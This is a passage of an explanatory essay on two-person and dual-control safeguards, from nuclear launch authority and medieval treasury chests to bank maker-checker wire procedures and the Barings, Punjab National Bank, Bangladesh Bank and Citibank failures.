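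In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's three mechanisms by simulating a simplified security system as it gained more guards. The results supported two of them, including common-mode error. The simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent, but not how often it operates at a real base.

The missile cases fit the argument unevenly. Malmstrom looks most like a common-mode failure, because the same pressure for perfect scores acted on everyone. Some of the shared influence started earlier, since investigators found evidence that instructors at the training base had led students to expect help on tests after they joined a missile unit. Shirking may also explain some of the silence, if officers assumed that someone else would report the cheating or that their commanders already knew.

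Under Rivet Save, the Air Force deliberately relaxed the watch and improved the lock to allow it. This resembles overcompensation, but the result may well have been safer than a rule that crews were ignoring. The open blast doors are a clearer example of people using up a safety margin, although the reports don't explain why the crews left them open.

These cases suggest that when two people have the same training, incentives and loyalties, the second adds less protection than might be expected. They don't show that one officer would have been safer than two, since a lone officer could also have slept or cheated, with nobody there who might object.

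### Who could give the order

A two-person rule at the missile or aircraft is meant to stop people from acting without an order. It protects much less against an order from a superior whom both people expect to obey.

Before he leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, Daniel Ellsberg studied nuclear command in the Pacific as a consultant. He recalled in Fresh Air's *Daniel Ellsberg Explains Why He Leaked The Pentagon Papers* that President Eisenhower had authorised senior regional commanders to use nuclear weapons if they lost contact with Washington. He said many officers below them believed they could also act in that situation. The commander of an air base at Kunsan, South Korea, told him he would send his planes off if he thought they were in danger. There was no procedure for calling the pilots back once they had a valid order to attack.

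The Press's *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (1977) reported an earlier version of the story, in which the officer was a major with 12 aircraft, each carrying a 1.1-megaton bomb. If this is accurate, the major could have got around central control without breaking a two-person rule at the aircraft, because the people who handled the bombs could have watched each other properly while carrying out his order.

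Both reports come from Ellsberg, so they do not corroborate each other. Schlosser also describes Eisenhower's secret delegation to about half a dozen senior commanders, and quotes a memorandum warning President Kennedy that a subordinate commander could start a nuclear war if he couldn't reach the president. This confirms the general danger of delegated authority, but not what a particular major at Kunsan believed.

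### One person at the top

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. This arrangement began as a restraint on the military. Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* traces it to 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. A general told the Army's chief of staff that a third bomb would soon be ready, and the chief of staff wrote back that nobody was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority.

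President Truman said in 1948 that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop an atomic bomb. The National Security Council made presidential control a formal policy that September. The weapons had no locks then, so it was sensible to keep the decision away from anyone who might physically have one. Knight-Boyle observes that the usual argument for the policy has since reversed, and its defenders now value it because it lets one person order a nuclear strike quickly.

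*Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair 2018) describes how such an order would work. The president would normally hold a conference with senior advisers, but wouldn't have to ask for their views or get anyone's consent. The defence secretary doesn't have to confirm the order, contrary to common belief. Staff in the Pentagon's war room would check a code that identifies the president, then send the launch order directly to the crews. Missiles in underground silos could launch within about five minutes of the president's decision.

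Many people take part in this process, and some of their checks are strict. But the code only establishes who gave the order, not whether it is lawful or wise. The two officers in a launch centre also authenticate the order, but neither is responsible for reviewing the president's judgement. A company would have a similar gap if it required two engineers for every change to an AI model but let its chief executive order any change.

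### Major Hering's question

In 1973, Air Force Major Harold Hering, who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, was training to be a missile launch officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. As he recalled on Radiolab (2017), the training stressed that each launch officer would control more firepower than all the generals in history had. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, he asked his instructor after class how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. He had assumed that a system of checks prevented one man from ordering a nuclear attack on a whim.

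The question was awkward partly because President Nixon was then in the middle of the Watergate scandal, but also because it had no good answer. Authentication codes could show Hering that an order was genuine, but he was asking about the person who gave it. The Air Force forced him out.

Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) describes Hering as asking an obvious question in a system that trained officers not to ask any. It also attacks the reliability screening of the time for treating willingness to kill millions on command as a sign of sanity. This description is hostile, but the present programme still screens out people who might refuse to turn a key.

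The argument for such screening is serious. If launch officers each decided whether a presidential order was wise, an enemy might doubt that the United States would retaliate, and unelected officers would have a veto over an elected president. But because the Air Force selects both officers for their willingness to obey a valid order, the second officer can't serve as an independent check on the order itself. Both will probably respond the same way to an order that is authentic but bad.

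### Proposals for a second official

Some reformers would put the additional person near the president. Blair considers a plan by the legal and security scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman one of the strongest. It covers first use, in which the United States uses nuclear weapons before an enemy does. The defence secretary would have to confirm that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would have to certify that it was legal.

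Confirmation by the defence secretary would help against an impostor, including someone who had broken into the communications system and forged a presidential order. It would not necessarily stop a reckless president, whose order would be genuine. The attorney general would review the content of the order, but Blair warns that this review could become a rubber stamp without clear legal guidelines written in advance. The president could also dismiss either official or choose people unlikely to object.

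A bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would go further and forbid first use unless Congress had declared war and specifically authorised a nuclear strike. Members of Congress don't work for the president, so they would be more independent than cabinet officials, but they would also be slower. Blair adds that once Congress had authorised a strike, the president could still make a terrible decision alone later in the same crisis.

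The main objection to all such plans is that they could take too long. An enemy missile could reach the United States in 30 minutes from the other side of the world, or in 15 from a nearby submarine. Blair estimates that a president might have six minutes or less to decide on a response. He reports that in exercises and real alerts, officials often failed to reach key advisers in time. If two particular officials each had a hypothetical, independent 80% chance of being available, both would be available only 64% of the time.

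If any one of five officials could consent, the chance of reaching one would rise to nearly 100%. But the president could also look for the most compliant of the five. A bank has the same weakness when the person making a payment can choose who checks it.

Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, describes a related objection, that requiring several people's consent for a launch could weaken deterrence. A threat to retaliate works only if an enemy believes it will be carried out, and the enemy might hope to prevent the launch by killing one of those people, or expect them to disagree until it is too late. Wellerstein takes this seriously, but he rejects the idea that the current system must be safe because it hasn't yet caused a disaster. He also thinks the image of a suddenly insane president is misleading. A president might order a disastrous escalation after a methodical discussion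 with aggressive advisers, and those who received the order might think it unwise but still feel bound to obey.

Blair doubts that military officers can be relied on to refuse an illegal order, a safeguard that defenders of the current system sometimes cite. The Pentagon would normally send the order straight to the launch crews at the same time as to senior commanders, who probably could not cancel it before the missiles left. Officers would also have to recognise the order as illegal, and Blair found it unclear where two commanders who had said officers would refuse illegal orders would draw the line.

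During Watergate, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger reportedly created an informal second check by telling the Pentagon to consult them before carrying out any strange orders from Nixon. Blair thinks this may have been prudent, but calls it an unreliable stopgap and a bad precedent. It depended on the initiative of two officials, and subordinates were quietly limiting an elected president's authority with no law authorising it.

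If consent were required only for first use, the president could still respond alone to a confirmed attack, which answers much of the objection about retaliation. But speed may also matter for first use if the president believes an enemy is about to strike. An exception for imminent attacks would allow a quick decision, though a president could then avoid the second official by claiming that an attack was imminent, unless someone else had to confirm the warning.

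## Banks: from the vault with two combinations to the payment with two approvers

English officials were using two locks to protect royal money nearly 800 years before the Air Force wrote rules about nuclear weapons. Richard son of Nigel, then a senior treasury official, described the practice in *The Dialogue concerning the Exchequer* in the late twelfth century. Each money chest had two different locks, and two knights held the keys. A strap around the closed chest carried the treasurer's seal. Neither knight could open the chest "except by common consent", and if both agreed to steal, they would still have to break the seal.

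The treasury also divided the work of receiving money. Four tellers counted the coins, the knights weighed them, and the treasurer's clerk recorded how much had come in and from whom. Anyone collecting money had to count it before leaving, because the treasury ignored later complaints.

Richard was describing an established routine and did not credit anyone with inventing it. An English ordinance of 1194, in a translation published by Fordham University, required a similar arrangement for records of loans by Jewish lenders, which were kept in a chest with three locks. Two Christians kept one key, two Jews kept another, and a group of clerks kept the third. Each lender also had his own copy of the contract with the borrower's seal on it, so he could show if someone altered the copy in the chest.

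### Three keys in the Spanish treasuries

In 1300, King Ferdinand IV of Castile ordered a three-key chest for money connected with the University of Salamanca. The cathedral, the university and the town council each held a key. *Organización y funcionamiento administrativo y contable de la Real Hacienda de Indias* (Donoso Anes, 2008) describes how the Spanish Crown later took this kind of chest to its American colonies. An instruction of 1525 barred treasury officials from taking money out unless all of them were present. The main reason was distrust of the treasurers, who had been solely responsible for the money and sometimes used it themselves.

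*Real Hacienda*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that the key holders also had separate jobs. The treasurer collected taxes and put the coins in the chest, while an accountant kept the books and certified each transaction. From 1528, all the officials also had to sign the entries in a common book kept in the chest. The Crown forbade viceroys and governors to hold keys, so even these senior officials could not open the chest themselves.

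The officials were liable for each other's losses. Escalona, a seventeenth-century writer quoted by Donoso Anes, defended this by arguing that a thief's colleague worked beside him with the same keys and books, and so probably knew of the theft or took part in it. An innocent but inattentive official could therefore have to repay what a colleague stole. This gave officials a strong reason to watch each other, but it may also have given them a reason to hide a loss that had already happened.

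Officials broke the rules continually. Judges in Mexico once asked whether one official could take in money alone if the others gave him written authority to act for them, and the Crown insisted on the existing instructions. Such an authority would have worked much like a shared password today, by letting one person act for all three.

### Vaults and signatures

Colleges also used shared chests, and some lent money from them. The History Blog's *Visitor identifies plant decorating medieval chest* describes a £20 loan fund that a Cambridge college set up in 1420, with three custodians for the chest.

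By the nineteenth century a bank could get a similar effect from a single lock. Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks* describes one that Linus Yale Jr. introduced in 1863, with two dials of 100 numbers each. The owner could set it to require both combinations or to open with either one. The first setting gave the bank dual control. The second let the bank open the safe when one employee was away, but it also meant that either of two people could open it alone. It is unclear how many banks chose each setting.

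Bankers were at first reluctant to buy time locks because nobody could open one before a set hour, including an owner with the right combination. They began to accept the locks after robbers kidnapped several bank managers in the late 1860s.

The FDIC's manual for bank examiners treats "joint custody" as another name for dual control. Joint custody applies to reserve cash, blank official cheques, unissued bank cards and spare keys, among other things. The manual claims that only collusion can bypass joint custody if the holders guard their keys and combinations carefully, but coercion can too, as at Northern Bank.

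Banks keep larger cash reserves under joint custody, but the FDIC recommends that each teller have a drawer that nobody else can open. If several tellers shared a drawer and $200 went missing, the bank could not tell who was responsible and might dismiss the wrong person. Sole access makes a small theft easier to commit but also easier to trace, and surprise counts help the bank detect it. With larger reserves, the bank accepts that a theft may be somewhat harder to trace in order to make it harder to commit.

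Requiring two signatures involved two people without having them open anything together. Newman Numismatic Portal's *Early Paper Money of America* records that the Massachusetts Bank issued notes in 1784 signed by its president, James Bowdoin, and its cashier, Samuel Osgood. A forger would have had to imitate both signatures, and a dishonest cashier could not issue a valid note by himself.

But signing took time. *Two Banks Under One Roof Revisited and Insight into Note Issuance* (1980) quotes the records of another American bank, whose president and cashier had to sign every note. Its founders authorised a first order of notes worth $100,020, and the sheets they listed come to 26,272 notes. At five seconds per signature, each man would have needed about 36 hours. They could hardly have examined each note closely at that pace, and the bank eventually allowed other people to sign.

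Computers removed much of this labour. A bank can now program its software to hold a transaction on a dormant account until a second employee approves it. The FDIC generally considers well-designed automated controls better than manual ones. Software can reliably refuse a payment that has only one approval, but it can't verify whether the approver read the payment details before clicking.

### Sending a large wire transfer

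Suppose a manufacturer asks its bank to wire $2 million to a new supplier. The bank might use Fedwire, a payment system the Federal Reserve runs for American banks. According to the FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2025), a set of procedures for examiners, settlement on Fedwire is "immediate, final, and irrevocable", and a single payment can be as large as one cent under $1 billion. The bank therefore has to catch any problem before it sends the money.

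An employee, the maker, first enters the amount and the supplier's account details from the customer's request, which the bank keeps on an approved form. Before a colleague looks at the payment, the software can reject it if it exceeds the maker's dollar limit, goes to a prohibited country or is entered outside permitted hours. These checks restrict what a dishonest maker, or a thief using his login, can attempt, but they usually won't catch a mistyped account number.

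Someone then calls the customer back to confirm the request, which is of little use unless it happens before the payment is released. The caller needs a number that the bank already had on file, because an impostor could have put his own number in the request. The customer is in effect the second person at this step, and he knows whether he sent the request, which nobody at the bank can know.

The call-back mainly defends against an outsider who has broken into the customer's email or online account. It also helps against a maker who has invented a request, as long as a different employee phones the customer. It is much less effective if a criminal has already deceived the customer, because a finance director who believes a fake supplier invoice will confirm the payment.

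A second employee, the checker, then verifies the order independently. If he sees only the maker's entry, he can notice an odd amount or destination, but a wrong account number will look as plausible as the right one. He needs to compare the entry with the original request to catch a typing error or a malicious change to the account number. A bank could also make him retype the important fields from the request, so that he can't approve the payment without looking at them.

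When the checker approves the payment, the software confirms that his login differs from the maker's and that his limit covers $2 million, then releases the money. A thief who has stolen only the maker's password can't get past this step. But one person with two accounts could be both maker and checker, because the software checks accounts rather than people. NCUA's *Wire Transfer Review Procedures* therefore tells examiners to verify that no user has more than one ID and that each ID belongs to an individual employee.

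After the money has gone, another employee, who neither sends nor receives wires, reconciles the bank's log of transfers with the statement of its account at the Federal Reserve. The NCUA expects credit unions to do this at least daily. The employee can then spot transfers that are missing from the log or whose amounts differ from it.

Reconciliation can expose a maker and checker who worked together to send money outside the normal process. But if they sent a false payment through the normal process, the log and the statement will agree, and the reconciler would also have to look at the customer's request to find it. The FDIC recommends reconciling against records from a different system, because someone who can falsify the payment system's records could otherwise falsify both sides of the comparison.

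A small institution may not have enough staff to separate all these jobs. NCUA allows a credit union with few employees to have a board member approve wires. This keeps a second person in the process, but a board member who rarely sees wire transfers may find it harder to spot an unusual one.

### Approval limits

A bank can't give every payment the attention it gives a $2 million wire. Suppose it sends 1,000 payments a day and a senior officer needs three minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 50 hours of senior staff time every day. Reviewing only the largest 40 would take two hours, and those payments may account for most of the money at risk.

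Banks usually solve this with approval limits that rise with seniority. The board of directors limits the authority it delegates to committees and officers, and managers set lower limits for the staff who enter and approve payments. For example, a supervisor might approve payments up to $50,000 and a department head up to $1 million, while anything larger would need two senior officers. A limit also caps the damage one careless or dishonest approver can do with a single payment.

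An employee can get around a limit on individual payments by splitting a large one. Someone who wants to steal $900,000 could enter 20 payments of $45,000, and none would reach the department head. A daily limit of $200,000 on the employee's total would stop him at the fifth payment. NCUA expects the software to enforce limits for each user and for the credit union's account as a whole. The account-wide limit matters if several users split a payment between them.

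A bank that raises approval limits with rank assumes that senior people review large payments better. They may have better judgement and more to lose, but they may also know less about a particular customer than the clerk does. And when a senior officer is the maker, the checker could be someone who reports to him.

### Keeping the roles apart

The separation of maker and checker depends on who has which rights in the software. In the FDIC's example, a loan officer should do at most one of three things: make a loan, pay out the money or accept repayments. An officer who could do all three might lend to an invented customer, take the money and record false repayments to hide the theft.

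Forbidden combinations of access rights can arise by accident. An employee who enters payments may move to a job approving them and keep his old rights, so examiners compare the list of users with people's current duties. They also look for former employees' accounts that still work, because a colleague who knew the password could use one as a second identity.

The person who creates user accounts has even more power. He could create an account for an invented employee, give it permission to approve payments, and use it to approve his own. The FDIC therefore recommends that administrators who set up users not be able to send money themselves.

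The requirement for a second person can also be only a software setting. In the Federal Reserve's wire transfer program, an ordinary user can view the verification settings but only a funds supervisor can change them, according to the Michigan Office of Credit Unions' *Wire Transfers* (2018). A dishonest supervisor could turn verification off, send a payment and turn verification back on. An examiner who checked the next day would see the correct setting.

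The program keeps a log of the settings before and after each change, which managers should review. But only a funds supervisor can print this log, so the people it is meant to monitor control access to it. The Federal Reserve's contact centre provides a separate report on changes to users and settings, which examiners can use to check what the supervisor gives them.

### Why banks require employees to take leave

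The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) recommends that employees in sensitive positions be required to spend at least two consecutive weeks away from their duties, because most internal frauds need "the constant presence of the offender" to avoid detection. The guidance gives no figures for this claim, but it is easy to see how an absence could expose a fraud.

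Suppose an employee steals a customer's loan repayment of $5,000. To hide the theft, he credits that customer with the next customer's repayment, and then has to find another $5,000 for the second customer. He must keep doing this and answer any complaints himself. If he goes away for two weeks, his substitute will probably get a call from a customer whose payment has not been credited.

A required absence can expose fraud only if someone else does the absent employee's job. If the work piles up until he returns, he can resume the concealment. The absence also has to be long enough for pending transactions to clear. The Federal Reserve wants banks to block his remote access and stop colleagues from carrying out his instructions. Otherwise, a loyal assistant following those instructions could keep the fraud going without understanding it.

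The substitute is a kind of second person who arrives later and does the absent employee's job. He may notice things that a checker reviewing one payment at a time would miss, such as a customer who always insists on speaking to that employee. But the leave achieves little if the substitute is an accomplice. The FDIC also recommends rotating staff between jobs without advance notice, which makes it harder for an employee to arrange for a friend to take over.

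Compulsory leave is much less useful against a single large theft. If an employee sends $2 million abroad on Monday and disappears, the bank will discover it without needing him to take leave, but only after the money has gone.

### Splitting a payment key

Banks also have to protect cryptographic keys, such as those that encrypt customers' PINs on the way from a cash machine. A key is a long string of ones and zeros, and anyone who has it may be able to decrypt everything it protects.

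To meet the card industry's requirement for split knowledge, a bank can give two custodians a random string each, called a component, which is as long as the key itself. A secure device combines the components one position at a time. If the two digits in a position are the same, the key has a 0 there, and if they differ, it has a 1. Here is an example with eight digits:

| | |
|---|---|
| First custodian's component | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 |
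| Second custodian's component | 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 |
| Resulting key | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 |

As with the split digit 7, neither component alone reveals anything about the key. The first custodian's component starts with a 1, but the key could start with a 1 or a 0, depending on the other component. To him, all 256 possible keys remain equally likely. Real keys are split the same way but are much longer, typically at least 128 binary digits.

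The key stays secret from each custodian only if the other's component is random. If the second custodian chose all zeros, the key would be identical to the first custodian's component, so the first custodian would know the key. It is therefore safer for a device to generate the components than for people to make them up.

The custodians must also enter their components accurately. If one of them mistypes a digit, the device produces a different key that looks just as random as the right one. A bank can catch this by having the device calculate a short check value from the finished key. The custodians compare this value with one recorded earlier, so they can confirm that the key is correct without seeing it.

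The bank has to keep the components apart for as long as it uses the key. If it stores both in one safe that one person can open, that person can rebuild the key. Staff changes can create the same problem. An employee who looks after the first component in March and the second in September can copy both and rebuild the key alone.

### Thresholds for money and for weapons

Banking rules differ from nuclear rules mainly because of how much damage a single failure can do. A bank handles thousands of payments a day and can survive losing a small one. It may be able to reverse a wrong entry in a customer's account, and it can insure itself against some losses. But it can't cancel a settled Fedwire payment and depends on the recipient to return the money. So it makes sense for banks to let a teller handle a cash drawer alone but require two people for a large wire.

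A bank can let a teller work alone because the drawer limits how much can be lost. Nuclear forces cannot set such a limit on the harm someone could do in a few minutes alone with a warhead, so the Air Force requires two people for every task that gives someone an opportunity to tamper. The same rule would be far too expensive for a bank, which handles many more payments each day than a base has such tasks.

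Banks can set thresholds by amount because the amount is known before the money moves. The amount is an imperfect measure of danger, since a small payment might be a criminal's test of a stolen account, but a computer can check it instantly for every payment. A company that runs an AI model would need a different measure. The number of words an employee changes in a system prompt, for instance, is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour will change.

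## Four bank failures: Barings, Punjab National Bank, Bangladesh Bank and Citibank

An employee who can both make a deal and record it can hide a bad one. Nick Leeson hid losses this way at Barings, a British merchant bank more than 230 years old. When Barings found out in February 1995, he had lost more than twice its capital.

### Barings: one man in charge of two offices

A trading firm normally separates its front office, where traders buy and sell, from its back office, which settles the trades and enters them in the books. Leeson ran both at Barings Futures Singapore. He had worked as a junior clerk at two other banks, and Euromoney's *Why Barings was doomed* reports that he developed and installed the Singapore back-office system. So he probably understood the records better than anyone who might have checked them.

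Barings had authorised Leeson to carry out arbitrage, which meant buying a contract on one exchange and selling the same contract on another where the price was slightly higher. This carries little risk because a gain on one side roughly offsets any loss on the other. He instead made large one-sided bets on Japanese shares and government bonds, hid the losses in secret accounts and reported profits to London.

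The Board of Banking Supervision, which advised the Bank of England, investigated and published the *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). In his summary of the report to Parliament the same day, the Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, said Leeson had begun hiding losses almost as soon as he took charge in 1992 (Hansard, 1995). The hidden loss exceeded £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, then reached £827 million at the collapse. Closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995).

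Barings had received warnings. In March 1992, its most senior executive in Singapore wrote to London that the bank was in danger of setting up a disastrous structure that could lose a lot of money. In August 1994, internal auditors considered the individual controls satisfactory, but saw a "significant general risk that the controls could be overridden by the general manager", Leeson. *The Role of the Regulators in the Collapse of Barings* (Mahmood, 1995) quotes both the letter and the audit.

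The auditors recommended that Leeson give up responsibility for the back office, but Barings didn't carry this out. The Independent, citing confidential documents from after the collapse, reported that senior staff held a series of meetings from October 1994 without taking action, and that Leeson avoided executives who wanted him to explain his trading.

### Why London kept paying

Leeson could hide losses in Singapore, but he needed cash from London to pay them. The exchanges required Barings to deposit money against its positions, and to deposit more when those positions lost money. Someone in London could therefore have acted as a second person by asking what each payment was for and comparing the answer with the trading records.

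Clarke told Parliament that Barings' London office sent the money without any independent check on the requests. Managers generally believed they were lending it to clients, but the credit committee never formally reviewed these loans. The bank was apparently lending clients more than £300 million against collateral of about £31 million. London also had some information about the account Leeson used to hide losses, but nobody analysed that information.

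Leeson's reputation probably helped him. At one point, managers credited his arbitrage with over 60% of the revenue from the group's worldwide derivatives business. Profits that large from nearly riskless trading should have looked suspicious, but they also made him valuable. Barings' draft accounts for 1994 showed a profit of £102 million after setting aside the same amount for bonuses, so a manager who questioned Leeson's results might have put his own bonus at risk. The official findings summarised by Clarke don't establish that bonuses kept anyone quiet.

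The confused management structure gave people another reason to leave the problem to someone else. Leeson nominally reported to several managers, and the inquiry found that nobody had accepted responsibility for his activities throughout 1994. The Reserve Bank of Australia adds that his authorised trading involved four Barings companies and large positions on two exchanges, so large payments seemed less strange.

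Leeson's rank mattered more directly in Singapore, where a back-office clerk who noticed a false entry would have had to challenge the manager who ran the office. Appointing a new head of the back office who still reported to Leeson would have formally satisfied the auditors without solving this problem. The new head would have needed to report to someone else and be able to compare the company's books directly with the exchanges' records.

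Prompt action on the audit might have saved Barings. At the end of 1994, its hidden loss was just over £200 million and its recorded capital was about £350 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia thinks the bank might have survived if it had discovered the loss then. The loss roughly quadrupled over the next two months, and a quarter of the eventual total came in a single day. With losses growing that fast, even a good monthly reconciliation could have come too late.

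### What happened after Barings

The Dutch group ING bought Barings for £1. The inquiry's lessons for management included clear segregation of duties and quick action on weaknesses that auditors find. It also made 17 recommendations to the Bank of England, which accepted them. The inquiry could not determine Leeson's motives or whether he had acted alone, partly because legal obstacles kept it from obtaining documents in Singapore.

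Singapore's inspectors blamed senior management as well as Leeson. The South China Morning Post's *Barings management blamed for collapse* quotes them describing "institutional incompetence".

An English court later barred three Barings directors from managing companies for four to six years. According to the University of Zurich's *Directors' Duties*, a case study of the judgment, the judge faulted them for leaving Leeson in full control of both offices, never having anyone assess his activities objectively, and not challenging his growing requests for money. The judge accepted that directors may delegate work and reasonably trust their staff, but held that they must still supervise the work. Seven other Barings directors received bans.

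Outside auditors had not provided a reliable second opinion either. In 2003, the High Court found that Deloitte & Touche's Singapore firm had been negligent in its audits for 1992 and 1993. It held the firm not liable for losses after April 1994 and, according to Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)* (2003), reduced the damages because of the Barings company's own failings. The next auditor, Coopers & Lybrand's Singapore firm, judged the controls satisfactory for 1994, which Clarke found hard to reconcile with Leeson's two jobs.

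### Punjab National Bank: guarantees missing from the ledger

In January 2018, companies linked to the jeweller Nirav Modi asked a Mumbai branch of Punjab National Bank, a large state-owned Indian bank, for guarantees that would let them borrow abroad. Staff asked for a cash deposit covering the full amount. The companies objected that they had obtained such guarantees before without a deposit, but the staff found no record of the earlier guarantees in the bank's main ledger.

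The guarantees were real messages that the branch had sent over SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange payment instructions and other financial messages. Each promised that Punjab National Bank would repay a loan if the borrower did not. Overseas branches of other Indian banks relied on these promises and lent the money.

The branch should have checked the customer's credit limit, taken security for the loan and entered the guarantee in the ledger. However, the bank had not linked its SWIFT terminal to the ledger, so staff could send a guarantee without recording it, and anyone who looked only at the ledger would see nothing wrong.

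The bank's first complaint to India's Central Bureau of Investigation covered eight guarantees worth about 2.8 billion rupees (roughly $44 million). On 14 February 2018, the bank disclosed fraudulent transactions of about $1.77 billion. Later estimates were about $2 billion. Modi and his uncle Mehul Choksi, whose companies had also received guarantees, have denied wrongdoing.

Investigators accused Gokulnath Shetty, a deputy manager, and Manoj Kharat, a junior employee at the branch, of sending the first group of guarantees. Public accounts differ on how the two men divided the work. In some, Kharat entered messages and Shetty approved them. In others, Shetty had passwords he should not have had, which could have let him act as both maker and checker.

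A personal security device for each employee would have made the fraud harder if Shetty used someone else's password, in which case the second person may never have seen the message. If Kharat knowingly entered false messages, the two men colluded, and the devices would have confirmed only that both took part.

Kharat could also have entered messages because his superior told him to, without understanding that they were improper. A junior maker may assume that a deputy manager has already checked the customer's credit, and the senior checker has little to check if he wrote the instructions himself. Both would then be relying on the deputy manager's information, which the junior employee would have had good reason not to question.

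In all of these versions, a reconciler outside the branch could have exposed the fraud by comparing the SWIFT log with the ledger, without judging whether a jeweller deserved credit. Finding eight guarantees in the log and none in the ledger, for example, would have been enough to show that something was wrong.

The fraud also lasted because loans made under new guarantees could pay off loans made under old ones. Suppose a company borrows $10 million at 5% interest and replaces the loan each year with one large enough to cover the interest too. After six years it owes about $13.4 million, even if it has taken no new money. The lenders keep getting repaid, so they have no reason to complain, but somebody at the branch has to keep issuing guarantees.

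Shetty had worked at the branch for about seven years, much longer than the bank's rotation policy called for, and retired in May 2017. The fraud was discovered eight months later, when the companies had to deal with other staff. Compulsory leave is meant to expose fraud in the same way. An earlier transfer might have exposed this fraud when it was much smaller.

The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, said it had warned banks about misuse of SWIFT at least three times since August 2016. After the disclosure it gave banks until 30 April 2018 to link SWIFT to their main ledgers, and in March it stopped them from issuing this kind of guarantee for imports. In 2019 it fined 36 banks for breaking its SWIFT rules.

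Linking the systems prevents an employee from sending a message with no matching ledger entry. Two colluding employees could still make a false ledger entry first, but it would be recorded where credit officers and auditors normally look, and it would count towards the customer's borrowing limit.

### Bangladesh Bank: several people's access, one intruder

On 4 February 2016, intruders inside the computer network of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, began sending payment orders over SWIFT. They asked the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank kept an account, to move almost $1 billion to accounts in the Philippines and Sri Lanka.

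| What happened to the money | Approximate amount |
|---|---:|
| Intruders requested, in 35 orders | $951 million |
| New York Fed did not pay, 30 orders | $850 million |
| New York Fed paid, 5 orders | $101 million |
| Bangladesh Bank recovered from Sri Lanka | $20 million |
| Reached accounts in the Philippines | $81 million |
| Philippine authorities returned in 2016 | $15 million |
| Remained missing after that | $66 million |

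SWIFT told its customers in May 2016 that the attackers in such cases had obtained valid credentials with authority to create, approve and submit messages. The attackers could then impersonate the employees who held those roles, so the software treated a message as approved even though no employee had approved it.

Public accounts are less clear about how many employees' credentials the intruders used at Bangladesh Bank, and whether anyone inside helped them. Bangladeshi investigators suspected some officials of negligence or complicity. In 2018 the United States charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over this theft and other attacks, and alleged that the intruders entered the bank's network after sending deceptive emails to its staff. The maker and checker rule could fail without deliberate help from an insider.

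The earlier estimate of a 0.04% chance that an attacker controls two accounts assumed that the thefts were unrelated and that each had a 2% chance. If both employees log in through a computer the attacker already controls, the chance of getting the second password after the first might be 90%. The chance of getting both is then 1.8%, almost as high as the 2% chance of getting one. Requiring a third login on the same computer would lower it only slightly.

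The intruders also interfered with the bank's message records, including the printer that normally produced paper confirmations. This weakened a separate control, because staff could not rely on the printouts to notice payments they had not made. The next day was Friday, part of the weekend in Bangladesh, so few people were at work that morning to investigate. By the time Bangladesh Bank tried to stop the payments, New York had closed for the weekend.

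The delay continued in the Philippines, where Monday 8 February was a public holiday for the lunar new year. Most of the $81 million left the recipients' accounts on Tuesday, even though Bangladesh Bank had asked the receiving bank to stop the payments before then. A person who could have recognised the fraud immediately was of limited use without a quick way to reach someone who had the power to freeze the money.

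The New York Fed and the banks that handled the money did stop most of it, though partly by luck. The New York Fed reportedly rejected the orders at first because they lacked required details, but the intruders corrected and resubmitted them. Many of the later orders included the word "Jupiter", from the address of the Philippine branch, which happened to match a name on a sanctions list and prompted a closer look. A bank handling the $20 million payment to Sri Lanka questioned a misspelling in the recipient's name.

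These checks were useful because they happened outside the network the intruders controlled. But banks can't rely on a spelling mistake or a coincidental street name to expose fraud. A better check would have compared the orders with Bangladesh Bank's usual payments, which seldom went to private individuals, and held anything unusual until someone confirmed it through a separate channel, as when a bank calls a customer back to confirm a payment.

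Bangladesh Bank's governor resigned in March 2016. Philippine regulators fined the receiving bank, Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation, one billion pesos, and a Philippine court later convicted its branch manager of money laundering. SWIFT introduced mandatory security requirements for its customers, including stronger login checks and separation of users' roles. Customers at first certified their own compliance, a weakness similar to the one the requirements addressed, because the same institution did the work and vouched for it.

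### Citibank: three people with the same mistaken belief

Citibank handled payments on a $1.8 billion loan that the cosmetics company Revlon had taken out in 2016. On 11 August 2020, the bank meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but through an honest mistake it sent about $894 million of its own money, enough to repay the outstanding principal as well.

Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in Manhattan reconstructed how the mistake happened in his February 2021 decision. Some of Revlon's lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for part of a new one. Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, could not easily process an exchange for only some of the lenders. Staff therefore entered the transaction as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan, which made the software calculate the interest due to every lender.

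They planned to keep the principal inside the bank by directing it to a "wash account", an internal account for this kind of bookkeeping. To do this, the maker had to enter the wash account in three fields, but he entered it only in the one labelled "principal". The software was therefore still set to send the principal to the lenders.

Citibank's "six-eye" review required three people. The maker and checker worked in India for Wipro, an outside contractor, and the approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. All three believed that the one field was enough to send the principal to the wash account. The approver replied that the transaction looked good and that the principal was going to that account.

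Citibank's written instructions said to fill in all three fields. The reviewers could have found the mistake by checking the entry against the instructions line by line, but they compared it with what they already believed. More careful attention to the same screen might not have helped, because a reviewer who thinks one field controls the principal will look at that field, see the right account number and feel reassured.

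Flexcube then displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, with a prompt to confirm the transaction. This should have been the last chance to catch the error, but the warning did not show the amount. The staff expected the interest payment to leave the bank, so they would have seen the same warning if the transaction had been correct. If it had shown the amount, $894 million, the checker would have seen a figure more than 110 times what he expected.

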